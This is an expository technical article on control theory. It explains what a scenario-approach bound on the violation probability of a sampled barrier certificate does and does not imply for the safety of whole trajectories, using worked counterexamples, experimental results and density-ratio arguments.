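# What a bounded probability of certificate violation implies for trajectory safety

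## Certificates, samples and what the scenario bound says

A dynamical system is a rule that turns the present state of something, such as the position and speed of a vehicle or the temperature of a reactor, into its next state. Control engineers often need to know that such a system will never enter a region they consider unsafe, whichever permitted state it starts from. Simulation cannot prove this, because there are usually infinitely many starting states and a trajectory, the sequence of states the system passes through, has no last step. A certificate can prove it for every trajectory at once. It is a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities, from which safety follows by a short argument.

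One of the inequalities has to hold at every state. Engineers cannot check this for many systems, so they check the inequality at thousands of randomly chosen states. The scenario approach, a statistical theory that Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in 2005 and 2006, then limits the share of states at which the inequality may still fail. Safety is a property of trajectories, so how far this limit supports it depends on where the failing states lie and how trajectories move among them.

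### Two certificates and one induction

Consider a system in discrete time, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where the map f has no randomness in it and the state x lies in a set X. Trajectories start in an initial set X0. Part of X is the unsafe set Xu, and the rest is the safe set. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions, which Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, state as follows:

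1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X0;
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in Xu;
3. B(f(x)) − B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

Condition 3, the one-step condition, compares the value of B at a state with its value at the next state. The safety proof is an induction on time. At time 0 the state is in X0, so B(x(0)) ≤ 0. If B(x(t)) ≤ 0 at some time t, the one-step condition gives B(x(t+1)) ≤ B(x(t)) ≤ 0. Hence B stays at or below 0 forever, and because B is positive on Xu, the trajectory never enters Xu. The states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant set, meaning that no trajectory leaves it once inside.

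*A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification* (Aminzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2024) includes a model small enough to check by hand, in which a price follows x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(5 − 2x(t)) on the interval from 0.5 to 2.7. Starting prices lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and prices from 2.6 upward are unsafe. Every step closes a fifth of the gap between the price and 2.5. The function B(x) = max(x − 2.5, 0) is a barrier certificate because it equals 0 on the starting prices, is at least 0.1 on the unsafe ones, and at each step either stays at 0 or is multiplied by 0.8.

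A Lyapunov function V is the corresponding certificate for stability, proving that trajectories converge to an equilibrium x\*, a state that f leaves where it is. It must satisfy V(x\*) = 0 and, at every other state, V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0. If f and V are continuous and the trajectory stays in a closed and bounded region, then for any c > 0 the drop in V per step has a smallest value m > 0 over the states of that region with V ≥ c. V loses at least m at each step while it is at or above c, so it eventually falls below c. Since this holds for every c > 0, V tends to 0 and the state tends to x\*. For the price model, V(x) = (x − 2.5)² works, since each step multiplies it by 0.64. In continuous time, the one-step condition becomes a condition on the sign of the derivative of B or V along the motion, and *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) treats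 barrier certificates in that setting.

Some variants of barrier certificates loosen the one-step condition. The finite-horizon version lets B rise by up to δ per step. If B is at most γ on X0 and at least λ on Xu, and γ + δT < λ, then no trajectory starting in X0 can reach Xu within T steps. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (Hu, Lopata and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to circuits with a fixed number of steps. The k-inductive version allows small rises from step to step as long as B does not rise over any k steps. Both variants make a certificate easier to find, but their conditions must still hold at every state.

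Every safe discrete-time system has a certificate, so it makes sense to search for one. Murali and colleagues prove that a certificate exists by setting B to 0 on every state that trajectories can reach and to 1 everywhere else. This B is not usable for computation, because writing it down requires already knowing the reachable states. Engineers therefore choose a template, such as polynomials of a given degree or a neural network, and search for suitable coefficients. If the search fails, the template contains no certificate, but the system may still be safe, as Hu and colleagues point out.

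### Why engineers sample the condition

Conditions 1 and 2 are usually easy to check because the engineer has an explicit formula for B and knows X0 and Xu, so software can often verify them directly. The one-step condition is harder because it contains f, which is often unknown. Aminzadeh and colleagues assume that the available models of a nonlinear system are imprecise, but that an engineer can put the real system (or a simulator of it) into a state x and record the next state f(x). Each such experiment tests the one-step condition at one point.

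The other reason is the amount of computation required. When f is known, software can in principle check the condition at every state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) mentions two families of tools for finding certificates: SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, and sum-of-squares methods, which prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. But requiring the condition at every state imposes infinitely many constraints, and Hu and colleagues judge that solving for the coefficients under all of them is generally infeasible once nonlinear functions are involved. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, note that problems of this kind are NP-hard in many cases, even when each constraint is convex.

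Some methods use samples only to find a candidate certificate, then use a solver to prove that its conditions hold at every state. These methods need no statistical bound. The scenario bound matters when such a proof is unavailable, either because f is unknown or because the solver does not finish.

### The scenario program

To sample, an engineer first chooses a probability distribution μ on X, the sampling measure, and draws N states x₁, …, x_N from it independently. Consecutive states of one trajectory depend on each other, so, as Aminzadeh and colleagues explain, each separate run of the system yields only one usable pair (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

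Next comes the search. Let B(q, x) be a weighted sum of fixed functions of x, with the weights q unknown but confined to a bounded range. A scenario program imposes the conditions at the samples only. In simplified form it minimises a slack variable η over q and η, subject to

- B(q, xᵢ) ≤ η at each sample in X0,
- 1 − B(q, xᵢ) ≤ η at each sample in Xu,
- B(q, f(xᵢ)) − B(q, xᵢ) ≤ η at every sample.

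If the optimal value η\* is 0 or less, the resulting B satisfies all its conditions at all N samples. The constraints are linear in q and η even when f is nonlinear, because f enters them only through recorded numbers. The program is therefore convex, and ordinary software solves it quickly.

The behavior of B between the samples remains unknown. The violation set W contains the states x in X at which the one-step condition fails, that is, where B(f(x)) − B(x) > 0. Its measure μ(W) is the violation probability, the chance that a fresh draw from μ lands in W. When μ is uniform, μ(W) is the relative volume of W, which Calafiore and Dabbene (2005), in *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty*, describe as the volume of "bad" parameters. Computing μ(W) exactly means evaluating integrals in as many dimensions as the state has, which *Sequential Randomized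 Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) calls very difficult in general, so engineers use an upper bound instead.

Campi and colleagues give the central theorem. Take a convex scenario program with d decision variables, choose ε and β between 0 and 1, and draw

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

samples. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the solution violates the constraints on a set of measure at most ε. If η\* ≤ 0, every state in W violates the program's third constraint, because there B(f(x)) − B(x) > 0 ≥ η\*. So μ(W) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β.

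Convexity makes this possible. In a convex program with d variables, at most d of the constraints determine the optimum, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. The remaining samples, at least N − d of them, therefore act much like an independent test of a solution that the others had already fixed. The extra d in the formula accounts for not knowing in advance which samples will determine the optimum. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory beyond optimisation to general decision rules, work that led to compression bounds.

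### Sample sizes

With d = 10 (say, nine coefficients and the slack), ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/β) is about 13.8, so N must be at least 2,000 × 23.8, or about 47,600. Halving ε doubles this, but reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁰ raises N only to about 112,100, a factor of 2.4. Campi and colleagues therefore recommend making β so small that it is zero for practical purposes. In their example, a controller with three decision variables needs 5,206 samples for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

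The formula is a convenient simplification of a sharper condition from the same theory, in which N has to satisfy

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. Solving this numerically for the same d, ε and β gives roughly 32,700 samples, about a third fewer. For a whole class of convex problems this condition is exact, so no general theorem can improve on it. Earlier versions were looser. Calafiore and Dabbene used a bound under which a least-squares problem with four variables, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001 required 386 samples, where the 2009 formula asks for 219. When they estimated the violation probability of their solution afterwards with a very large number of samples, it came to 0.0051, about a twentieth of the ε they had paid for. The guaranteed figure can be very conservative in a particular case.

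A different calculation applies when the candidate B is fixed before the samples are drawn, whether it came from a neural network, an earlier dataset or a guess. Suppose μ(W) is greater than ε. Each sample then misses W with probability below 1 − ε, and all N of them miss it with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Making that at most β takes

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05 this is 2,995 samples, and the candidate has to pass all of them. The inequality is the d = 1 case of the exact condition above, but its proof doesn't need convexity. At the stricter β = 10⁻⁶ the figure is 13,809, which is still less than a third of the 47,600 that the ten-variable program needs. The smaller number is enough only if the samples are fresh. If the engineer adjusts B after seeing a failure, the samples that revealed the failure can't be used to test the new B.

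The state dimension affects these numbers only through the template. A full quadratic in 12 state variables has 91 coefficients, so with the slack, d = 92 and N is about 211,600.

The number of samples needed grows much faster with dimension for methods that aim to eliminate W altogether. These methods rely on the Lipschitz constant of a function, a number L such that the function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If balls of radius r around the samples cover all of X, and L is the Lipschitz constant of B(f(x)) − B(x), then this expression is at most η\* + Lr at any state. If that sum is no greater than 0, the one-step condition holds everywhere. Aminzadeh and colleagues do this kind of check for the price model, with a slightly different one-step condition and L = 0.1188, r = 0.00008 and η\* = −0.0053. The check took 109,971 samples for a one-dimensional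 state.

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) uses random samples instead of a grid, but the number of samples it requires also grows exponentially with the dimension. An engineer who does not know f must estimate L from data as well. Even so, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) reports that scenario methods for barrier certificates of stochastic systems typically require Lipschitz constants.

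### What ε and β range over

The parameter ε is a share of states. It caps the probability that the certificate the program produced fails the one-step condition at a new state drawn from μ. The bound is the same for any μ, as *Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (2012) observes, but the practical meaning of ε depends on μ. Campi and colleagues allow μ to describe either how likely situations are or how much weight the engineer gives them. In a barrier search, μ usually describes the engineer's weighting. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, sample uniformly and state that their measure is "not the true state distribution".

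The parameter β concerns the dataset as a whole. It caps the probability that random sampling produces a dataset so unrepresentative that the bound ε is false. In the extreme case, all N samples are the same state. The 2021 paper on stochastic systems describes β as the maximum fraction of runs that give a wrong answer when the algorithm is run many times, each time on a new dataset.

Wu, Xue and colleagues guarantee that, with confidence 1 − β, if the procedure accepts a certificate, then the bound holds. So β limits how often the procedure accepts a bad certificate across all datasets, including those on which it accepts nothing. The proportion of bad certificates among the accepted ones can be larger than β. This matters at β = 0.05. If an engineer tries only a hundred fixed candidates, all with μ(W) above 0.001, up to five on average will pass 2,995 fresh tests each, and every accepted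 certificate will be bad. At β = 10⁻⁶ the concern mostly disappears.

### Three quantities

The theorem does not involve time. A statement about trajectories also needs an initial distribution μ0, from which the starting states are drawn, and a horizon T, the number of steps of interest. Such a statement bounds the probability that a trajectory with a random start becomes unsafe within T steps. If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state is the only source of randomness.

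In the price model, the relevant quantities can be far apart. We can replace the valid certificate with the candidate B(x) = x − 2.55, which is negative on the starting prices and positive on the unsafe ones. The price rises whenever it is below 2.5, and this B rises with it, so W is the interval from 0.5 to 2.5. Under uniform sampling, that is 91% of the state set.

| Quantity | What is random | Does the theorem bound it? | Price model with B(x) = x − 2.55 |
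|---|---|---|---|
| μ(W), the measure of the violation set | one state, drawn from μ | Yes: at most ε, with confidence 1 − β | 0.91 |
| Chance that a trajectory ever visits W | the starting state, drawn from μ0 | No | 1 |
| Chance that a trajectory becomes unsafe | the starting state, drawn from μ0 | No | 0 |

Every trajectory starts inside W, and none passes 2.5. The candidate is useless as a certificate, as sampling would quickly show, but the system is safe. Visiting W means only that B increases at some step, and B can increase many times without becoming positive.

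The last two rows are related by an inequality: if conditions 1 and 2 hold exactly, the chance of becoming unsafe is never larger than the chance of visiting W. Under those conditions, B is at most 0 at the start and positive at any unsafe state, so a trajectory that becomes unsafe must have passed through a state at which B increased, and that state belongs to W. A bound on the chance of visiting W would therefore be enough for a trajectory-level statement.

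The theorem bounds only the probability that a single state drawn from μ lies in W. A trajectory visits up to T states before the horizon, and f determines which ones. The scenario program does not ensure that those states resemble draws from μ, so the induction can fail even when W has tiny measure, if trajectories enter it.

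## How a small violation set makes trajectories unsafe

If conditions 1 and 2 hold at every state, a trajectory can become unsafe only after visiting W. For starting states this is an inclusion between two sets:

{x(0) : the trajectory becomes unsafe within T steps} ⊆ {x(0) : the trajectory visits W before step T}.

When W is non-empty, the safety proof establishes nothing beyond this. Depending on f, every trajectory may enter W or none may, so the set on the right can have any probability from 0 to 1 under μ0, however small ε is.

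### An interval with a hole in it

In this example, trajectories can start anywhere in the safe interval [0, 1], and every state above 1 is unsafe. The map f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5(x − 0.5) halves the distance to 0.5 at each step, except in a hole of length 0.00001 centered at 0.5, where f sends every state to 2. The candidate certificate B(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.5 is at most 0 on [0, 1] and positive above 1, so conditions 1 and 2 hold exactly. Outside the hole, B(f(x)) = 0.5|x − 0.5| − 0.5, which never exceeds B(x). Inside the hole, B jumps from about −0.5 to B(2) = 1, so W is the hole.

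An engineer tests B on 2,995 states drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the number required for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05 when the candidate is fixed in advance. The probability that they all miss the hole is (1 − 0.00001)²⁹⁹⁵, or about 97%. If they do, the engineer certifies that μ(W) ≤ 0.001. This bound is correct, and the true value is a hundred times smaller.

The trajectory that starts at 0 moves to 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and after t steps its distance from 0.5 is 0.5/2ᵗ. After 17 steps the distance is 0.0000038, so the state is in the hole, and at step 18 it is 2. The endpoints 0 and 1 are the starting states farthest from 0.5, so every other trajectory enters the hole at least as soon, and all trajectories are unsafe by step 18. This is true for any μ0, including the uniform distribution that supplied the samples.

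Shrinking the violation set W delays unsafe behavior only slightly. If W has length m, the last trajectory to become unsafe does so at step ⌈log₂(1/m)⌉ + 1, which is step 35 for m = 10⁻¹⁰. Making W 100,000 times smaller would support a bound ε 100,000 times tighter, but would add only 16 or 17 steps.

A stricter condition at the samples would not have exposed the problem either. Aminzadeh and colleagues use a one-step condition of the form B(f(x)) ≤ κB(x), where κ is a constant of at most 1, and a κ below 1 forces a positive B to shrink at every step. Without its constant term, the candidate is |x − 0.5|, which satisfies this condition with κ = 0.5 everywhere outside the hole and so passes at the samples. But because its value halves at each step, trajectories move toward its minimum, which is where the hole is.

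The violation set can even have zero length. Let f(x) = 0.5 for every x other than 0.5, and let f(0.5) = 2. With the same B, the violation set is the single point 0.5. Its uniform measure is zero, so random samples miss it with probability 1 however many the engineer draws, and the bound ε = 0 would be true. A trajectory that starts anywhere else is at 0.5 after one step and at 2 after two. This map is artificial, but definitions in this literature allow it. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, assume only that f is Borel measurable, a condition that allows jumps at single points. They call a set ε-almost-invariant if the states that leave it at the next step have measure at most ε. Here the interval [0, 1] meets this definition with ε = 0, yet every trajectory that starts in it leaves by step 2.

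A system can also be safe despite a large violation set. Suppose trajectories start in [0.25, 0.75], the hole is removed, and f instead sends every state of [0, 1] outside [0.25, 0.75] to 2. The one-step condition fails at all of those states, so μ(W) is 0.5 under uniform sampling, 50,000 times its value in the example with the hole. But f maps [0.25, 0.75] into [0.375, 0.625], so no trajectory ever reaches W and all of them stay safe. Uniform sampling would almost certainly find a violation in the first few samples and reject this safe system, although it accepts the unsafe one 97% of the time.

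### What makes a small set dangerous

The position of W relative to the motion matters more than its size. If the hole moves from 0.5 to 0.9, with the same length and certificate, only trajectories that start in it become unsafe, because the ordinary rule maps all of [0, 1] into [0.25, 0.75]. Under a uniform initial distribution, that is one trajectory in 100,000, whereas all of them are unsafe when the hole is at 0.5. Each step halves the distance between any two trajectories, so when the hole is at 0.5, each step doubles the length of the interval of starting states that end up in W. Stabilizing controllers are similarly designed to bring every trajectory to the same equilibrium, so every trajectory encounters a fault near that equilibrium.

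The equilibrium is also where a certificate has no margin. Outside the hole, B falls by half the distance to 0.5 at each step, so the decrease shrinks to zero as the state approaches 0.5. A different B would not help, because an equilibrium x\* maps to itself, so B(f(x\*)) − B(x\*) = 0 for any function B. Close to x\*, the one-step condition holds only by a small margin, if it holds, and a small error in a learned B or an imprecise f can break it.

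Margin can also mean how far below 0 B is when a trajectory enters W. Suppose the hole at 0.5 sends states to 0.9 instead of 2. The one-step condition still fails there, because B rises from about −0.5 to −0.1. Every trajectory falls into the hole, jumps to 0.9, and is back in the hole 17 steps later, repeating this cycle forever. No trajectory becomes unsafe, because each rise in B is smaller than this margin and the steps between visits restore it. At the edge of the set {B ≤ 0} this margin is zero, so any rise in B takes the trajectory out of the set.

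*Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) draws a similar distinction for Lyapunov functions. It allows a bad set containing every state where the function V does not fall at least as fast as a chosen rate. V can still fall while a trajectory crosses this set, and it grows only in the part where its derivative is positive.

A violation set this small can have such a large effect only if f also changes very abruptly. To push a state near 0.5 out of [0, 1], a continuous f would have to climb from about 0.5 to above 1 within a distance of 0.000005. That requires a Lipschitz constant of about 100,000, or 300,000 if f peaks at 2. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a map that sends 0.5 out of the interval must also violate the one-step condition at every state within 0.045 of 0.5. W would then be at least 0.09 long, and at least one of 50 uniform samples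 would land in it with probability 99%.

This protection weakens quickly as the dimension grows. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.045 fills only about 10⁻¹³ of a unit cube, so uniform samples would almost never land in it.

### Violation rates and failure rates in experiments

Constructed examples show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with learned certificates. Few experiments measure both how often a certificate's condition fails at sampled states and how often simulated trajectories fail. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) reports both for a quadcopter that balances a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four inputs. A state is safe if the quadcopter and the pendulum do not tilt too far. The certificate is a control barrier function, used with a controller that passes on the commands of a separate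 "nominal" controller until the state reaches the boundary of the certified set. At the boundary, it changes those commands just enough to stop the barrier function from rising. The condition fails at a boundary state if no thrust and torque within the motors' limits can prevent that rise.

They trained a neural network as the barrier by alternating between searching for the boundary states with the worst violations and adjusting the network to reduce them. For comparison, they also tuned a barrier with a simple hand-chosen formula. They then sampled states uniformly from the boundary and counted how many violated the condition. They also simulated trajectories (rollouts) from random states inside the set, ran each until just after it reached the boundary, and recorded whether it left the set. They repeated the rollouts with three nominal controllers: one that does nothing, a linear quadratic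 regulator (LQR, a standard stabilizing controller), and a more aggressive LQR.

| Barrier | Boundary states that violate the condition | Rollouts that leave, no nominal control | Rollouts that leave, LQR | Rollouts that leave, aggressive LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.00% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.98% |
| Hand-designed | 21.32% | 21.32% | 19.72% | 19.72% |

The failure rate is close to the violation rate and never exceeds it, but much of this agreement comes from the design of the rollouts. Each rollout stops just after it first reaches the boundary, so it tests the condition at roughly one boundary state. In the experiment, trajectories were no more likely to reach a violating state than uniform sampling was to draw one. Because this compares only two ways of choosing a single state, it is limited evidence that the violation rate is a fair estimate of the risk to a trajectory.

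That is useful to know about this quadcopter, but it gives little information about a long flight that returns to the boundary many times. If each return carried an independent 0.38% chance of leaving the set, a flight with 100 returns would have a 32% chance of leaving it. Real returns are unlikely to be independent, and if the controller steered them to the same part of the boundary, the probability of leaving could be much lower or much higher.

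After training, Liu and colleagues ran their search for longer to find the worst violation of the learned barrier. It found one of 15.19, against an average severity of 1.75, though they note that the worst violation is rarely encountered. Their controller is also discontinuous in the state, because its correction switches on abruptly at the boundary. The safety mechanism itself can therefore produce the kind of abrupt change that the interval example needs, even where the physics is smooth.

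A neural barrier trained to satisfy a condition at individual states can still allow many unsafe trajectories. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) trained neural barriers for 15 simulated systems. In one version, they sampled states uniformly and penalized violations of an equation that depends only on the barrier's value and slope at each state. In another, they also trained the same network to match labels for a sparse set of states. They computed these labels by searching over whole trajectories from each state. To test a barrier, they ran the system from states it classed as safe and counted the trajectories that violated the safety constraint.

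With the pointwise equation alone, 88% of these trajectories failed for a cart balancing a pole, 76% for a landing rocket and 99.98% for the trunk of a four-legged robot. With the trajectory labels, the failure rates were 0.16%, 1.17% and 0.07%, respectively. The pointwise equation was enough on simple systems, such as point masses with controlled acceleration, where its failure rates were 0.03% or less.

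These results do not isolate the effect of a small W. Derajić and colleagues measure only rollouts, so the condition may have failed at many states in the bad cases. Their equation also has useless solutions, such as any constant below the constraint function everywhere, and training can settle near one of them. The comparison does show that fitting a condition state by state can leave a barrier whose predictions about trajectories are almost all wrong, and that adding information about trajectories repairs it.

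Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, use an ε-barrier function, which satisfies the barrier conditions except on at most a fraction ε of the boundary's surface area. They state that this no longer implies safety in the standard sense, because a trajectory may cross the boundary in the "leaking" area where the conditions fail. For a neural controller that keeps a car on a path, they divided the neighborhood of the boundary into grid cells and computed a bound on the barrier's rate of change in each cell. The uncertified share was 0.95% for a simple vehicle model, 13.6% for one with tire slip and 8.86% in a racing simulator. These figures may overstate the violations, because a cell that satisfies the conditions stays uncertified if the computed bound is too loose.

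Qin and colleagues also compared three controllers on the two vehicle models, starting trajectories at random inside the barrier. The neural controller, for which they had trained the barrier, let the smallest share of trajectories escape. This fits path tracking, in which the controller steers the car toward the middle of the road, away from the leaks at the boundary. Because the grid locates the leaks, Qin and colleagues can also compute which states might reach one within 50 time steps and warn a human driver in those states. A scenario bound gives the size of W but not its location, so it cannot support this calculation.

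*SABLAS* (2022) trains barriers from data for systems whose equations are unknown. The paper notes that the barrier conditions may occasionally fail in testing even after the training loss has reached zero, and that an error bound is available if the test states have the same distribution as the training states. In the example with the hole at 0.5, that assumption holds at time 0, when both distributions are uniform on [0, 1], but fails one step later, when the states occupy only the middle half of the interval.

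Another response is to check the condition while the system runs, at the states the trajectory visits. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for systems with random disturbances, where a valid barrier must not rise on average. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ ≥ 0 is a weight chosen before δ is known. If the barrier is valid, the score reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so an alarm at that level is evidence against the barrier.

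The monitor is best at detecting a certificate that fails slightly at many visited states, because the evidence accumulates. Cao and colleagues state that it does not predict entry into the unsafe set, and in the interval with the hole it gives no warning. The stake depends on recent changes in B and is zero when they have been negative. On the way to 0.5, B falls at every step, so the stake remains at zero and the score at 1. B first rises on the jump to 2. The stake for that step is still zero, so the score stays at 1 even though the state is now unsafe.

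## How the sampling measure relates to the states a trajectory visits

In the interval example, the samples are uniform over [0, 1], but every trajectory moves toward the hole at 0.5. Most systems have some mismatch of this kind. One can calculate how much it weakens a scenario bound by comparing the sampling measure μ with the distribution of the state at each time step.

### From one state to T steps

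Suppose the starting state comes from the initial distribution μ0, and let μ_t be the distribution of x(t). For a set A of states, μ_t(A) is the chance that the trajectory is in A at time t. A trajectory visits W before time T if x(t) is in W for at least one t from 0 to T − 1. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so

P(trajectory visits W before time T) ≤ μ0(W) + μ_1(W) + … + μ_{T−1}(W).

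The scenario bound limits μ(W), whereas this sum contains μ_t(W). The density ratio C_t links the two. It is the smallest number for which μ_t(A) ≤ C_t μ(A) holds for every set A. Taking A = W gives μ_t(W) ≤ C_t μ(W) ≤ C_t ε, and therefore

P(trajectory visits W before time T) ≤ ε (C_0 + C_1 + … + C_{T−1}).

Under conditions 1 and 2, only trajectories that visit W can become unsafe, so this statement applies to whole trajectories. It holds with the same confidence 1 − β as the scenario bound. The confidence does not fall as T grows, because W is a fixed set and μ(W) ≤ ε is a single claim that does not depend on the time step.

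The ratio has to cover every set A because the scenario bound gives no information about where W lies. The ratio is never below 1, since μ_t and μ both have total probability 1, so the right-hand side is never below Tε. The ratio can be much larger than 1 even at time 0. In the price model, starting prices fill an interval of length 0.1 inside a state set of length 2.2, so C_0 is 22 if μ0 and μ are both uniform.

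In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from recorded transitions, the same ratio is called the "concentrability coefficient". *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which credits the idea to Rémi Munos, explains that it was introduced because researchers can choose the distribution from which they sample states, but the dynamics then transform it. Versions in that field often take the largest ratio over every sequence of controllers, whereas a certificate for one fixed closed loop (the system together with its controller) needs the ratio only for that loop.

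The bound is useful only if every C_t is finite. This requires μ_t to have a density with respect to μ, which means that any set with zero probability under μ also has zero probability under μ_t. μ must therefore cover every region that trajectories visit. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) sets the coefficient to infinity when no such density exists. The condition fails at time 0 if every trajectory starts from one known state and μ is uniform, because a single point has uniform measure zero. It also fails for the map that sends every state except 0.5 to 0.5. After one step all the probability is on one point, so C_1 is infinite and the bound does not guarantee safety, even though ε = 0.

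Random disturbances can keep the ratio finite. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) note that their version of the condition holds whenever the distribution of the next state, given the present one, has a bounded density. If that density is at most K times the density of μ, then C_t ≤ K at every t ≥ 1, regardless of the earlier states. In general, according to *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), noisier dynamics give a smaller coefficient. But K can be very large. If μ is uniform on a unit cube and the noise spreads the next state evenly over a smaller cube of side 0.1 inside it, K is 10 in one dimension and 10¹⁰ in ten.

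### Why contraction makes the ratio grow

What a trajectory does after its first visit to W does not affect whether it has visited W, so the ratios can come from any map that agrees with f outside W. For the interval map, the ordinary halving rule without the hole is convenient. If μ0 and μ are both uniform on [0, 1], the state at time t under this rule is uniform on an interval of length 2⁻ᵗ around 0.5. Its density there is 2ᵗ times that of μ, so C_t = 2ᵗ.

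A trajectory has visited the hole by time t exactly when its start lies within 2ᵗ × 0.000005 of 0.5, so the true chance of a visit by time t is min(1, 2ᵗ × 0.00001). An engineer who knows only that μ(W) ≤ 0.001 computes 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 2ᵗ) = 0.001 × (2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1).

| Time t | C_t | True chance of having visited W by time t | Bound computed from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
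| 4 | 16 | 0.016% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.26% | 51.1% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.51% | above 100% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65.5% | above 100% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 100% | above 100% |

From t = 9 the bound is at least 1, so it is vacuous. Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from ε, which is a hundred times the true measure of the hole. With the true measure in place of ε, the same formula overstates the probability by a factor of less than two until the bound exceeds 1. The growth in C_t comes from the system itself, so a more careful derivation would not remove it.

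Taking more samples extends the bound by only a few steps. To show that the chance of visiting W before T = 20 is at most 1%, the engineer needs ε ≤ 0.01/(2²⁰ − 1), or about 10⁻⁸. For a candidate fixed in advance and β = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 1.4 billion samples, and each further step doubles the number. The price model contracts more slowly, by a factor of 0.8 per step, which gives C_t = 22 × 1.25ᵗ. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 94% for T = 11 and vacuous for T = 12.

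If μ gives zero probability to the single point x\*, then C_t grows without bound whenever a Lyapunov function proves that every trajectory converges to the equilibrium x\*. For any neighborhood U of x\*, μ_t(U) tends to 1 as t grows, while μ(U) stays fixed. Since C_t is at least μ_t(U)/μ(U), it eventually exceeds any number below 1/μ(U). Shrinking U makes 1/μ(U) arbitrarily large, so C_t tends to infinity. Convergence therefore makes samples from a fixed μ less and less informative about later states.

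In continuous time the growth has an explicit rate. Chen, Ahmadi and Ames (2019), in *Optimal Safe Controller Synthesis*, use the Liouville equation, which describes how a cloud of states moves under the dynamics dx/dt = f(x). If no states enter or leave the cloud, its density ρ along a trajectory satisfies

dρ/dt = −(∇·f) ρ,

where the divergence ∇·f is the rate at which the flow expands small volumes. Where the flow compresses volume, the divergence is negative and the density grows exponentially. In discrete time, if f is smooth and invertible, each step divides the density by the factor by which f scales volume near the state.

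The effect is stronger in higher dimensions. If f halves all ten coordinates of a state, it scales volume by 1/1,024, so C_t = 1,024ᵗ. With ε = 0.001, the bound for T = 2 is 0.001 × (1 + 1,024) = 1.025, which is more than 1.

Chen and colleagues also show how to compute the density at a given state and time by following the trajectory backward to its start, reading off the initial density there, and integrating the equation forward again. This gives C_t if f is known, but then an engineer may also be able to check the one-step condition directly. When f is a black box, C_t is also unknown, and the scenario samples do not provide it.

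### When the dynamics preserve the sampling measure

A barrier certificate, unlike a Lyapunov function, does not require trajectories to converge, so C_t need not grow. The best case is one in which the dynamics preserve μ, meaning that if x has distribution μ, then f(x) has distribution μ too. Rotations preserve area, and frictionless mechanical systems preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta. If μ0 = μ, then μ_t = μ at every time, every C_t equals 1, and the bound becomes

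P(trajectory visits W before time T) ≤ Tε.

If μ0 differs from μ, the bound is C_0Tε, where C_0 is the maximum ratio of μ0 to μ, because the dynamics do not increase this ratio. With ε = 0.001 and μ0 = μ, a run of 100 steps has at most a 10% chance of visiting W, but at 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful. Lowering the bound to 1% over 10,000 steps requires ε = 10⁻⁶, or about 13.8 million samples for a fixed candidate at β = 10⁻⁶. Collecting that many samples is demanding but possible, and the number required grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially.

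The bound Tε cannot be improved in general. Suppose the state is a point on a circle of circumference 1 that moves forward by ε at each step, and W is an arc of length ε. The sets of starting states that reach W at times 0, 1, 2, … are neighboring arcs that do not overlap, so the chance of visiting W before time T is exactly Tε as long as Tε ≤ 1.

In the favorable case, where f preserves μ, the average of B over μ is the same before and after a step, so B cannot fall at some states without rising at others. A barrier that satisfies the one-step condition at almost every state must then be constant along almost every trajectory, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. A learned B will only approximate such a conserved quantity, so it will rise slightly at many states. The finite-horizon certificate fits these systems better because it tolerates a rise of δ per step, and W then contains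 only the states where B rises by more than δ.

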